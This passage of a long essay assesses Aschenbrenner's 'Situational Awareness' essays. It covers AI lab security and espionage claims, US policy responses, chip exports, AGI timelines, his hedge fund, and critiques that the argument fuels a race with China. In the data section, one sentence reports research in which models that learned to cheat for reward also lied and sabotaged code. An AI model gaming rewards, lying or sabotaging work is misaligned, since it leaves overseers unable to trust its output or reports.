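Ball's own doubts about a Manhattan Project were broader. He asked whether AGI would be less like a bomb than like electricity or the computer, which make weapons possible but are not weapons themselves. He also asked who would lead the project, who would choose between the labs' technical approaches, and whether the labs' many employees who are not American citizens could work on it. He doubted that the United States would win a race run by government command, because China can build power stations and concentrate its chips in one place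 very quickly.

Ball granted that Aschenbrenner had a better reason than the bomb comparison. If AGI needed data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might be the natural way to build them. In November 2024 Ball wondered whether anyone would need such facilities. Within two months OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in them over four years. Private investment on that scale weakens the cost argument for a public project and leaves security as the main reason for one.

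### Gladstone AI and the data centres

The clearest documented case of the essays' influence is an April 2025 report on lab security by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI and national security. The report calls the essays an influential manifesto, cites the Commission's recommendation, and links to Ivanka Trump's post. It also repeats Aschenbrenner's prediction that shocking demonstrations or accidents will one day wake Washington up, and that proposals that now seem outrageous, from locking down the labs to nationalising their research, will then reach the president's desk.

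They had not learned to worry about lab security from Aschenbrenner, though. From 2022 to early 2024 they had interviewed people at frontier labs, who told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models and that executives at some labs were shutting down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all of it. Aschenbrenner opens his security chapter by predicting that the leading Chinese AGI labs will be in San Francisco and London. Both versions may well come from the same gossip, which was circulating before anyone published it.

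For the new report, the brothers spent a year investigating how the government might build superintelligence securely and how the attempt could fail. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, lab researchers and executives, data centre builders, and constitutional lawyers. They and a team of former special forces who specialise in cyberespionage also visited a large American technology company's data centre.

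TIME, which saw a redacted version before publication, described the main findings. The brothers had heard of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. In another case, attackers targeted a single component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months, but they failed. The brothers also thought a hypothetical attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, though the public version leaves out how it would work.

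Much of this concerns sabotage, which the essays barely discuss. Aschenbrenner's measures would make a data centre hard to break into or leak from, but they would do less for an operator waiting for a replacement transformer. Many important parts for data centres come mostly or only from China, and the brothers expected deliveries to slow "mysteriously" as the United States approached superintelligence. Security professionals described to them a scenario combining theft and sabotage, in which an American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence and China copies what it needs, quietly disrupts the lab's further work, and hands the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. In Aschenbrenner's account, theft puts China level with the United States, but if sabotage followed, the United States would fall behind.

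Chinese parts also make a secure project slower to start. Harris and Harris thought that bringing the supply chain home would take years, and that a national project needed a new data centre with security designed in from the beginning. Edouard Harris told TIME that existing sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level, which could leave companies with dozens of what he called "stranded assets".

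The brothers conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab and that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". They also make an argument that Aschenbrenner did not. They suggest that because American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies and Chinese agencies face no such restriction, the Chinese government might at any given moment know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does.

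These claims depend on anonymous sources. The public report does not identify the data centres, the stolen property or the date of the theft. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, including phishing emails sent to OpenAI employees, the Google engineer accused of taking AI code, and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key that gave access to customers' data. None of these involves the weights of a frontier model, so the claim that states were regularly stealing weights rests on what lab employees told Harris and Harris. Their firm advises the government on AI security and so has something to gain from alarm, though that doesn't make its findings false.

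Part of Aschenbrenner's case has outside support. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to TIME that criminal gangs had stolen intellectual property from Nvidia, and said Chinese intelligence is far more capable than those gangs. Like much of Aschenbrenner's case, this is an inference from what China could do. It makes thefts likely but doesn't show that any particular one took place.

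OpenAI rejected a former researcher's claims that it had two weaknesses that would let a state steal its weights, and that it had left one of them open for months after someone reported it internally. A spokesperson said that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, that they "appear outdated", and that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security programme. The brothers themselves reported some improvement over the previous year, but nothing close to what it would take to stop a state attack.

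One former OpenAI researcher quoted in the report did not think the company underestimated the danger. He said his guess was that its leaders expected a light penalty at most for poor security, but thought strong security might make them lose the race. If he is right, more warnings will achieve little, and Aschenbrenner was justified in thinking that somebody has to impose the same rules on every lab.

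Harris and Harris depart from the essays in other ways. They think Chinese labs are "genuine contenders, even absent espionage", so secure labs are necessary but not sufficient for a lasting lead. They take seriously the possibility that nobody can control a superintelligence, and recommend giving those responsible for containment the power to block the development of more capable systems. Their project would also go on the offensive, using intelligence to disrupt similar projects abroad. They propose a chain of command modelled on the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

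They do not argue for or against launching a national project. They are not very neutral, though, since they also want the government to start building secure facilities at once and describe in detail what a project would need. Still, not taking a side let them address officials who disliked the idea. They said that they had spoken to dozens of congressional offices and that the unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment, so only they have made the claim about circulation. Neither claim shows whether anyone acted.

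### Congress, the Action Plan and Arnold

By the summer of 2025, some members of Congress were speaking about AGI in public. At a June hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the *Matrix* films to illustrate AGI fighting humanity. He also announced a bill that would require AI to be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, warned about AI that could automate AI research, and about China getting it first. In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, Abby Babby (2025) urged people who brief policymakers to watch the whole hearing.

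Moran's worry is the central one in Aschenbrenner's argument. Krishnamoorthi's was different. He wanted no AI released until people knew it was safe, "whether it's American AI or Chinese AI", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The newsletter credited the lawmakers with a degree of "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The phrase was the journalist's, and the lawmakers' remarks are better evidence that the ideas had spread than that they had come from Aschenbrenner.

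The Trump administration, which was moving towards fewer rules, published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan asked the defence and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to work with leading developers to guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also called for high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*, the administration wanted more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, found no details of planned export controls on chips.

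The administration accepted that spies threatened the labs and that the government should help protect them. It did not adopt compulsory vetting or government-run security for private labs, and it reserved the strongest protection for the government's own work. Biden's memorandum had set out much the same policy.

Two weeks later Jason Ross Arnold, a scholar who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, argued that this was not enough. Arnold (2025) published *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* in War on the Rocks, a site read by officers and defence officials. He wrote that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI was approaching human-level ability on a scale of months. He argued that companies racing towards AGI resembled private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories more than ordinary businesses, and that Washington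 should treat them accordingly.

Arnold did not think that a full Manhattan Project was necessary. He proposed rules in three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from perhaps a little public disclosure.
- Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety and run safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for the weights and for new algorithms and architectures.
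- High-risk models would need something close to military protection: secure data centres that the government audits, a classification system that makes the models and the methods behind them state secrets, and federal vetting and clearance for staff, with continuing training and programmes to detect insiders.

A task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and national security officials would sort models into tiers. The criteria would be how far a model can make decisions alone, plan strategically and resist attempts to change its goals, and whether it has both civilian and military uses. Arnold gave no thresholds, and the proposal's severity depends almost entirely on them. If the top tier included every new frontier model, the proposal would come close to Aschenbrenner's lock-down, without merging the labs. With higher thresholds, the top tier might be empty for years.

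Arnold's evidence shows how many warnings about lab security rested on a few sources. For the state of the labs he relied mostly on Harris and Harris, along with FBI warnings and the Google case. He also called the labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", in quotation marks. The phrase is Andreessen's, and Aschenbrenner had quoted it in his security chapter, though Arnold could have found it elsewhere. Its use by all three is not independent evidence that the labs were insecure.

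Arnold also presented the opposing case, for light-touch regulation, which he said labs, their lobbyists and some conservatives supported. They held that companies already had every reason to avoid both a Chinese victory and a disaster of their own making. In their view, the United States would stay ahead if companies could innovate quickly while export controls slowed China down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed a middle option, a federal rule requiring labs to publish their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks.

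Arnold's answer to Amodei is convincing as far as it goes, because publishing a safety plan does not keep out spies. He answers the others that even a well-meaning company cannot hold off a determined state alone. They could reply that this justifies government help, which the Action Plan already offered, but not making research a state secret. Arnold hoped to soften the opposition by having the government share the cost, so that companies would see security as an investment rather than a burden.

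He did not address Ball's question about foreign staff. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. The labs would lose a good part of their talent if a rule kept these researchers out of the top tier.

Arnold also pointed to the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. Aschenbrenner had asked for the NSA to test the labs' defences, but under the bill it would only give advice.

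### Manhattan Project language and commercial policy

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that explicitly referred to the Manhattan Project. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that compares the essays' forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026, the order mobilised the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. But the frontier labs did not merge, Congress did not appropriate trillions, and the government did not invoke the Defense Production Act for a project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected. A DX rating depends on that act, so the Commission's proposal had made no more progress than his.

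The government drew closer to the labs as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and its Claude became the first AI model authorised for classified networks. This looks a little like Aschenbrenner's forecast that the labs would become something close to defence contractors. However, a defence contractor has to protect the classified work it does for the government, and the contract leaves the company in control of the rest of its research.

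Chip policy went the opposite way from what Aschenbrenner had expected. In May 2025 the administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's late attempt to control where in the world advanced chips could go. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, in return for 25% of the revenue. A month later a new rule had officials review such exports case by case instead of presuming they would be refused. Aschenbrenner had ranked secrets above chips, so this alone does not refute his priorities. But he had assumed that a government that took AGI seriously would tighten control of both. The looser chip policy also weakened the position of those who had relied heavily on export controls in answering Arnold.

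The Gulf is a similar case. Aschenbrenner argued in the essays that nobody would have done the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. He feared that a foreign government could steal the weights from a data centre on its soil or, in a crisis, seize the building. In November 2025 the administration authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to two Gulf companies, G42 of the Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia. By May 2026 HUMAIN had installed its first 18,000, and Stargate UAE, which is eventually to draw five gigawatts of power, was under construction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that he forecasts technology well because its trends are regular, but politics badly because elections, staff changes and coalitions are not. The criticism is fair, although he did not expect the national project until 2027 or 2028.

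The most recent agreement between the White House and the labs, signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but no court can enforce it. The labs promised to police themselves, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted, two years earlier, a government that could imprison people for leaking.

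| What the essays asked for or expected | What had happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government-run security for the labs | The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan offered information and cooperation. The accord of September 2026 is voluntary. | Partial help, no takeover |
| Government vetting and clearances for lab staff | Neither presidential document imposed them on private labs. Arnold was still proposing them in August 2025. | Not adopted |
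| A national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed one in November 2024. The labs had not merged by May 2026, and the Genesis Mission used national laboratories. | Not done, but the date has not passed |
| Tighter controls on chips | The government scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, allowed H200 sales to China that December, and eased licensing in January 2026. | Reversed |
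| No AI clusters in the Gulf | The government authorised 70,000 chips for two Gulf companies in November 2025. Stargate UAE was under construction by May 2026. | Reversed |

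## The criticism that the danger was overstated

A reader can accept that the labs had poor security and still think Aschenbrenner was alarmist. He may have expected AGI too soon and presented guesses about espionage as fact, and he had a financial stake in his forecasts.

### If AGI is not near

Kannegieter worried that officials could justify almost anything if they believed that superintelligence would decide which country dominates the world and that the contest would be over in a few years. His examples were nationalising the labs, restricting the work of foreign researchers and banning some large models. He thought such measures could also stifle the research and collaboration that safety depends on.

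He based his warning on the Cold War. In the red scares, the American campaigns against suspected communists, fear of infiltration destroyed lives and livelihoods. Domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, helped lead the United States to back coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam. The parallel holds even if the threat is real, because the Soviet Union did have spies in the United States and the hunt for them still ruined people who had nothing to do with espionage. A similar hunt in AI would probably fall first on the many Chinese nationals at American frontier labs.

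The Cold War can't tell anyone whether AGI is close, though, and Kannegieter spent most of his article on that. He cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work such as their own by 2060, and of automating all labour only after 2100. AGI in 2037 would therefore still be much earlier than the average researcher expected, and it would leave ten more years for safety research and for governments to build some trust. In his view, Aschenbrenner could reach 2027 only by making four "leaps of faith":

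- GPT-4 was about as capable as a bright high-school student. Kannegieter replied that a student can drive a car and can almost certainly be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, so a single scale for people and models hides where the models fail.
- Models can reason. He said flatly that they can't, and that they match patterns in their training data. Models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", and GPT-4 got no more than 10% of sums right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.
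- Data will not hold the labs back. He cited an estimate that good public text could run out around 2028, and expected copyright lawsuits and a flood of AI-written text to make things worse. Much expertise, like a master chef's, was never written down at all.
- Researchers will cure hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. An AI researcher that builds on its own fabrications soon produces nothing useful, and Aschenbrenner used the word once in 165 pages.

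The claim that models can't reason has fared worst. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had a verified score of 97.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%. Kannegieter had cited ARC as proof that the field was not running out of tests. The foundation had to write harder ones, and it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the third version, but models still cannot. However, the best model score on that version rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions.

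Kannegieter had also doubted that models would gain much from working through problems step by step, because they would still have to choose the right steps. Within months OpenAI released o1, a model that uses far more computation for each answer, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits Aschenbrenner with describing this kind of model before it existed. It also tracks his forecast for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, on which Claude 3 Opus scored 60% when he was writing. He expected models to master it within a generation or two, and by May 2026 the best score was 94.3%.

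On data, both men were partly right. Labs gained less than before from training on more text, as Kannegieter expected, but made up for it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing well. He had objected that this suits Go, which has a clear winner, but that most tasks have no such measure of success. Labs found enough tasks with a clear measure, such as mathematics problems and code that either runs or doesn't. His objection still applies where the reward is a poor measure of what people want. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat for reward also lied and sabotaged code.

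His strongest surviving objection concerns reliability over long, open-ended work, which bears directly on whether AI can replace an AI researcher. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and labs have since released stronger models.

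### The current forecasts

Aschenbrenner has hardly moved his dates. In an investor letter of November 2026 he predicted superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027 and superintelligence by 2028, according to MarketWatch's *After nearly going bust in the summer, this AI hedge fund* (2026). Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that he also expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That may not be what Aschenbrenner means by automation, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

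Other forecasters disagree with him, and with one another, by decades:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported his odds in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, roughly 1,800 people together put "weakly general AI" in August 2028. A similar number put the "first general AI system" in October 2032.
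- The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 2050, for those cases in which it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 2047.

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only AI that can do AI research, a much lower bar, and Clark's question is the closest to that. Clark also works for a company that sells AI, while the institute's panel has no such stake. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

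AGI by 2027 still looks early to most forecasters, but it no longer looks absurd. Kannegieter's reasoning survives in a narrower form, because uncertainty about the date is a reason to take some precautions now and delay others. Suppose it takes four years to build a data centre that can keep out the strongest states. If AGI arrives in 2032, a lab has to start by 2028, and if it arrives in 2028, the lab should have started in 2024. Starting too early wastes money, but starting too late can't be fixed. A government can nationalise an industry or exclude foreign researchers fairly quickly, and either would harm people if the forecast turned out to be wrong, so there is a good case for delaying those steps until the evidence is stronger.

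Kannegieter's list of desperate measures did not include ordinary improvements to lab security. His objection applies strongly to the Project and the security clearances, but hardly at all to Aschenbrenner's short-term demand that labs guard their methods as well as a secretive trading firm does.

### Claims that nobody could check

In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that labs were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who attack with tools that other people wrote. He said a spy could get the labs' secrets just by going to a San Francisco party or looking through office windows, and that selling them to the Chinese Communist Party would at least be more honest. He also repeated Andreessen's remark about China's "nightly downloads" without qualifying it.

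Aschenbrenner's evidence for these claims is much weaker than his language. He named no case of an amateur breaking into a frontier lab. The closest he came was citing DeepMind's admission that it was at level 0 of its own scale, but that scale measures how well a lab protects model weights from serious thieves, and a lab at level 0 could still keep amateurs out. The FAR.AI speaker guessed that most frontier labs had nearly finished SL2, which would put them past that stage. The hack of OpenAI's internal forum, which became public a month after the essays, gives Aschenbrenner some support if the intruder really was a private individual.

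The Google case shows that an insider could steal code. Aschenbrenner thought the engineer got caught only because he made other mistakes, such as promptly founding start-ups in China. The essay's long list of what intelligence services have done elsewhere shows what they could do to a lab, but not that they had done it.

Andreessen called his claim an assumption, and his suggested method, bribing cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, was hypothetical. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the chapter. Aschenbrenner wrote that American AI research was "way ahead" of China's and that the Chinese government probably hadn't grasped the importance of AGI, so it wasn't yet making its most extreme efforts. Copying everything every night would already be a considerable effort. Perhaps China had the files and lacked the chips or people to use them, but then stolen secrets would be worth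 less than Aschenbrenner claimed.

It would have been very hard to prove either man wrong. A lab that finds no intruder may have missed one, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the hidden software flaws states exploit go undetected for seven years on average. To his credit, he dated his forecast of leaked breakthroughs, but he didn't name the breakthroughs. If Chinese labs later used the same methods, the labs might have stolen them, read about them or found them independently.

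Kannegieter made a similar complaint about the AI forecasts. He allowed that the labs might have secret advances that would answer his objections, but he wanted them published so that others could test them. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. Kannegieter also objected that Aschenbrenner hid his caveats behind much more definite headlines.

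In a defence quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner told Patel that he is very uncertain, and that he tells "the modal story", the most likely course of events, because people need something concrete. But the most likely story can still be unlikely. If each of the six premises of his security argument had an independent 80% chance of being true, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The premises are probably not independent, and a 26% chance of losing a contest this important would justify spending a great deal on security, but not telling readers that basically nothing else will matter.

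The better reply is that a lab shouldn't wait for proof of a theft before improving its security. The argument also doesn't need the wilder claims, because it rests on labs being unable to keep out a determined state, which is much easier to show. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, draws on RAND's report to argue that AI companies are "a long way from state-proof security", and does so without mentioning script kiddies. It adds that better security matters even for a lab that couldn't withstand the best cyber operations. That is enough to support Aschenbrenner's premise that the labs' defences are weak. His next premise, that China will take what the labs fail to protect, needs evidence of China's intentions and of how useful the secrets are, which strong language doesn't provide.

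The labs are partly to blame for the shortage of facts, because an independent audit in 2024 could have refuted the claim about amateurs if it was false. The regular NSA break-in tests that Aschenbrenner asked for would have let at least the government check his claims.

### The fund

Kannegieter noted that when the essays came out, their author was already raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, quotes the firm's website for the fund's premise that AI will be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next ...". Early backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe.

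The figure of $45 billion for the fund's peak in the summer of 2026 included borrowed money and stakes in private companies, as *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) explains. In July, when AI shares fell, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded holdings to a larger rival, Citadel. In November it was managing a little over $10 billion, mostly in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), citing the Financial Times. About $5 billion of that was in Anthropic.

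The fund's filing with the American securities regulator gives a much smaller figure, listing nine positions worth $1.58 billion at the end of September. In *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, Singh (2026) warns against reading that as the fund's total assets. Several of those shares fell steeply in October, and the filing doesn't show whether the fund still held them.

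Aschenbrenner therefore profits if investors come to share his view of AI's speed. This conflict of interest is clearest in his revenue forecasts. His fund projects that Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $420 billion by the end of 2027 on cautious assumptions and $1.2 trillion on bolder ones. Analysts expected about $130 billion for 2027 as a whole, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). A full year's revenue is not the same as the rate at the year's end, but the gap is still wide, and half of his fund depends on which forecast is more accurate.

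Aschenbrenner's financial interest in lab security is less clear. A lock-down would slow the companies he has invested in, and a government takeover could cost their shareholders dearly. But Mint also reports that the investor Gavin Baker warned that the fund's strategy depends heavily on the leading labs keeping their competitive advantages. A lab loses such an advantage if its methods leak, so better protection for Anthropic's secrets would also protect the fund's largest holding. Aschenbrenner told investors that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade".

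Aschenbrenner did not hide the fund, and he discussed his investment ideas at length with Patel. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests alongside their advice, but that no such rule covers essays. It adds that Patel, a friend, didn't press him on the matter. Aschenbrenner repeated another friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came this decade, his own labour would lose value but his investments would gain, and if it didn't, he would still be in his twenties with a career ahead of him.

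A motive like this is a good reason to check a person's claims, but not to reject them. The trends in computing power and DeepMind's rating of itself are public, and his motive doesn't make them less reliable. Readers have more reason to doubt what they must take on his word, such as the unnamed security expert, the friends with stories about ByteDance and the talk in San Francisco. Even there, the timing counts in his favour, since by his own account he was complaining about OpenAI's security before he had a fund.

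The fund's results are weak evidence about lab security in either direction. The fund was up 439% for the year at the end of June, then lost 65% in three months, but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Its listed holdings are mostly bets on data centres, electricity and memory chips, which could pay off even if China had copied all the San Francisco labs' secrets. Borrowing largely caused the July crash, and without it the fund would probably have survived the same fall in prices.

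Aschenbrenner's critics have interests too. OpenAI had a reputation and customers to protect when its spokesperson disputed his description of its security, and it published no audit to support her account.

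## The criticism that the argument speeds up the race

Kannegieter thought Aschenbrenner had exaggerated the danger. Other critics share Aschenbrenner's fear of superintelligence, and some accept his timeline. They object that if enough officials believe in a race with China, there will be one, and that a race would make superintelligence more dangerous for everybody.

### How a belief can start a race

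The critics think a persuasive description of a race to superintelligence could start one, even if neither government was trying to build it. American officials might read that China will soon build superintelligence and that the winner could disarm the loser. They would then fund a crash programme and put the labs under guard. Chinese officials would see a rival preparing to disarm them and start their own programme, which Washington would take as proof that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and it responds in kind. Security dilemmas usually begin with weapons, but the critics think the description alone could be enough to begin one.

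Patel put this worry to Aschenbrenner, who called it a tough trade-off and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator who responded to the essays, thought the idea was more likely to reach China through American policymakers. If they came to see AI mainly as a military matter, he argued, Chinese officials would pick up the idea from them, and Xi Jinping wouldn't need to read the essays.

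Hanania's reasoning depends on how governments make decisions. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out which policy serves their goals, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what their peers are doing. Hanania thinks the second explains a good deal of Chinese policy. For example, he argues that China has no programme of genetic enhancement because nobody else has one, though some Americans expected it to breed a cleverer population because they thought it lacked Western scruples. After an outcry among Western ethicists, a Chinese court gave the scientist He Jiankui three years in prison for creating the first gene-edited baby. The physicist Steve Hsu could not get permission in 2010 to sequence the genomes of very intelligent Chinese children, even with their parents' consent.

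He adds that short timelines strengthen the point, because if superintelligence is two or three years away, China has little time to mount a crash programme unless somebody alerts it. He also thinks a China focused on AI makes things worse whether or not researchers can solve the control problem quickly. If they can't, the United States would want to be able to slow down alone, and if they can, it has no need to rush against a rival that isn't focused on AI.

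The analogy with genetics has a weakness. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Hanania cites nothing similar for embryo selection. Chinese officials could also infer a good deal from the chip controls that Washington imposed in October 2022, 20 months before the essays. Since they were already paying attention to AI in general, Aschenbrenner could at most have alerted them to AGI in particular.

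### Securitisation and the choice of what to protect

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, made the most developed version of the criticism in an essay of July 2024. He drew on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience agrees. Measures that would normally be unthinkable then become acceptable. COVID-19, for example, led to lockdowns, while many other diseases have never prompted anything like them. Futerman also imagined a power station near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the station, but it would consider attacking the launch site of a missile that killed five people on its territory.

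The threats may be real, but under this theory people choose how to describe them, and the choice affects what they do next. If they describe AGI as a threat to the nation, the enemy is China, and the natural remedies are secrecy, speed and military superiority. The remedies for a threat to humanity are restraint and shared rules, because the enemy is then the technology itself.

Futerman took his evidence from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied why states so often fail to deal with threats to the whole species. According to the abstract of his dissertation, which appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Futerman lists seven more that Sears treated more briefly,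 including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change.

Sears found that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act for humanity. When they agree on a common danger, they can take extraordinary measures against it. When each describes the danger as a matter of national security, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the threat, and the measures fail. He called this "macrosecuritization failure". He thought three things determined which description wins:

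- how stable the balance of power is;
- how much influence the domestic groups that make the security case have over the state;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

The atomic case is the closest parallel to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed international control under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans had one. Futerman sees more hope for AI because nobody has superintelligence yet, so an agreement would not require either side to surrender it.

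He then applied the theory to the essays, which use the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity. Futerman calls the essays performative, meaning they help create the dangerous world they claim to describe. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to need enormous sums and eventually a government project. Governments spend on that scale only when they think survival is at stake, so by persuading them that it is, Aschenbrenner could shorten the timeline he was predicting.

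The word count is a crude measure. Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, and he wanted a lead over China partly to gain time for that work. Futerman's claim about money also looks weaker now that private companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres without a national project. His criticism of the remedy is stronger. Washington would have to treat AI as a contest for survival to build the lead, then stop treating it that way to use the lead for safety, just when winning looked possible.

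Episodes from the Second World War and the Cold War suggest how hard that would be. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government AGI project should spend heavily on finding out how far China has got, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take catastrophic risks. It adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

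Neither precedent fits Aschenbrenner perfectly. The people who warned of a missile gap thought America was behind, while he thought it was well ahead and about to lose its lead. The missile gap comparison works better against officials who claimed that China was already racing. The Manhattan Project shows that espionage can be real even when the belief in a race is false. The American government misjudged its German competitor, but it still had good reason to guard its secrets because Soviet spies were working on the project.

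Sears's cases show that national rivalry and failure go together, but they don't establish which causes which. Stable relations between great powers might produce both the language of common danger and the agreement, and bitter rivalry might prevent them. Sears's theory allows for this, since the balance of power is one of his three conditions. Futerman also wrote that the national framing was "definitionally" dangerous because Sears had shown that it leads to macrosecuritisation failure. Readers objected that a definition can't prove anything about the world, and he conceded that he had worded the point poorly.

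He concedes much more on lab security itself. He accepts that better cyber-security and limits on the spread of model weights might be useful, and says governments could easily pursue them through ordinary politics. He objects to the emergency, and above all to the Project.

Early in 2025, a student of international relations raised a related objection in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *National Security is Not International Security*. The post first argues that technology rarely decides wars, because states fight most of them with limited aims and means. The United States, for example, withdrew from Afghanistan although its economy was nearly 1,200 times larger. This barely applies to Aschenbrenner's argument, because he feared a weapon that could disarm a great power all at once. The post's more useful argument is that securitisation comes in degrees. Governments treat small battlefield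 nuclear weapons differently from those that could destroy a country, and they could likewise single out particular AI dangers without treating every advance as a threat. The student complained that after DeepSeek released R1, Americans worried that the company was Chinese and thought less about its decision to give the model away. By the same reasoning, a government could treat the theft of model weights as a security matter and leave the rest of AI research alone.

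### The Manhattan Trap

Futerman returned to the subject that December with Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, did not ask whether the case for racing was true. They granted its assumptions and tried to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
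2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
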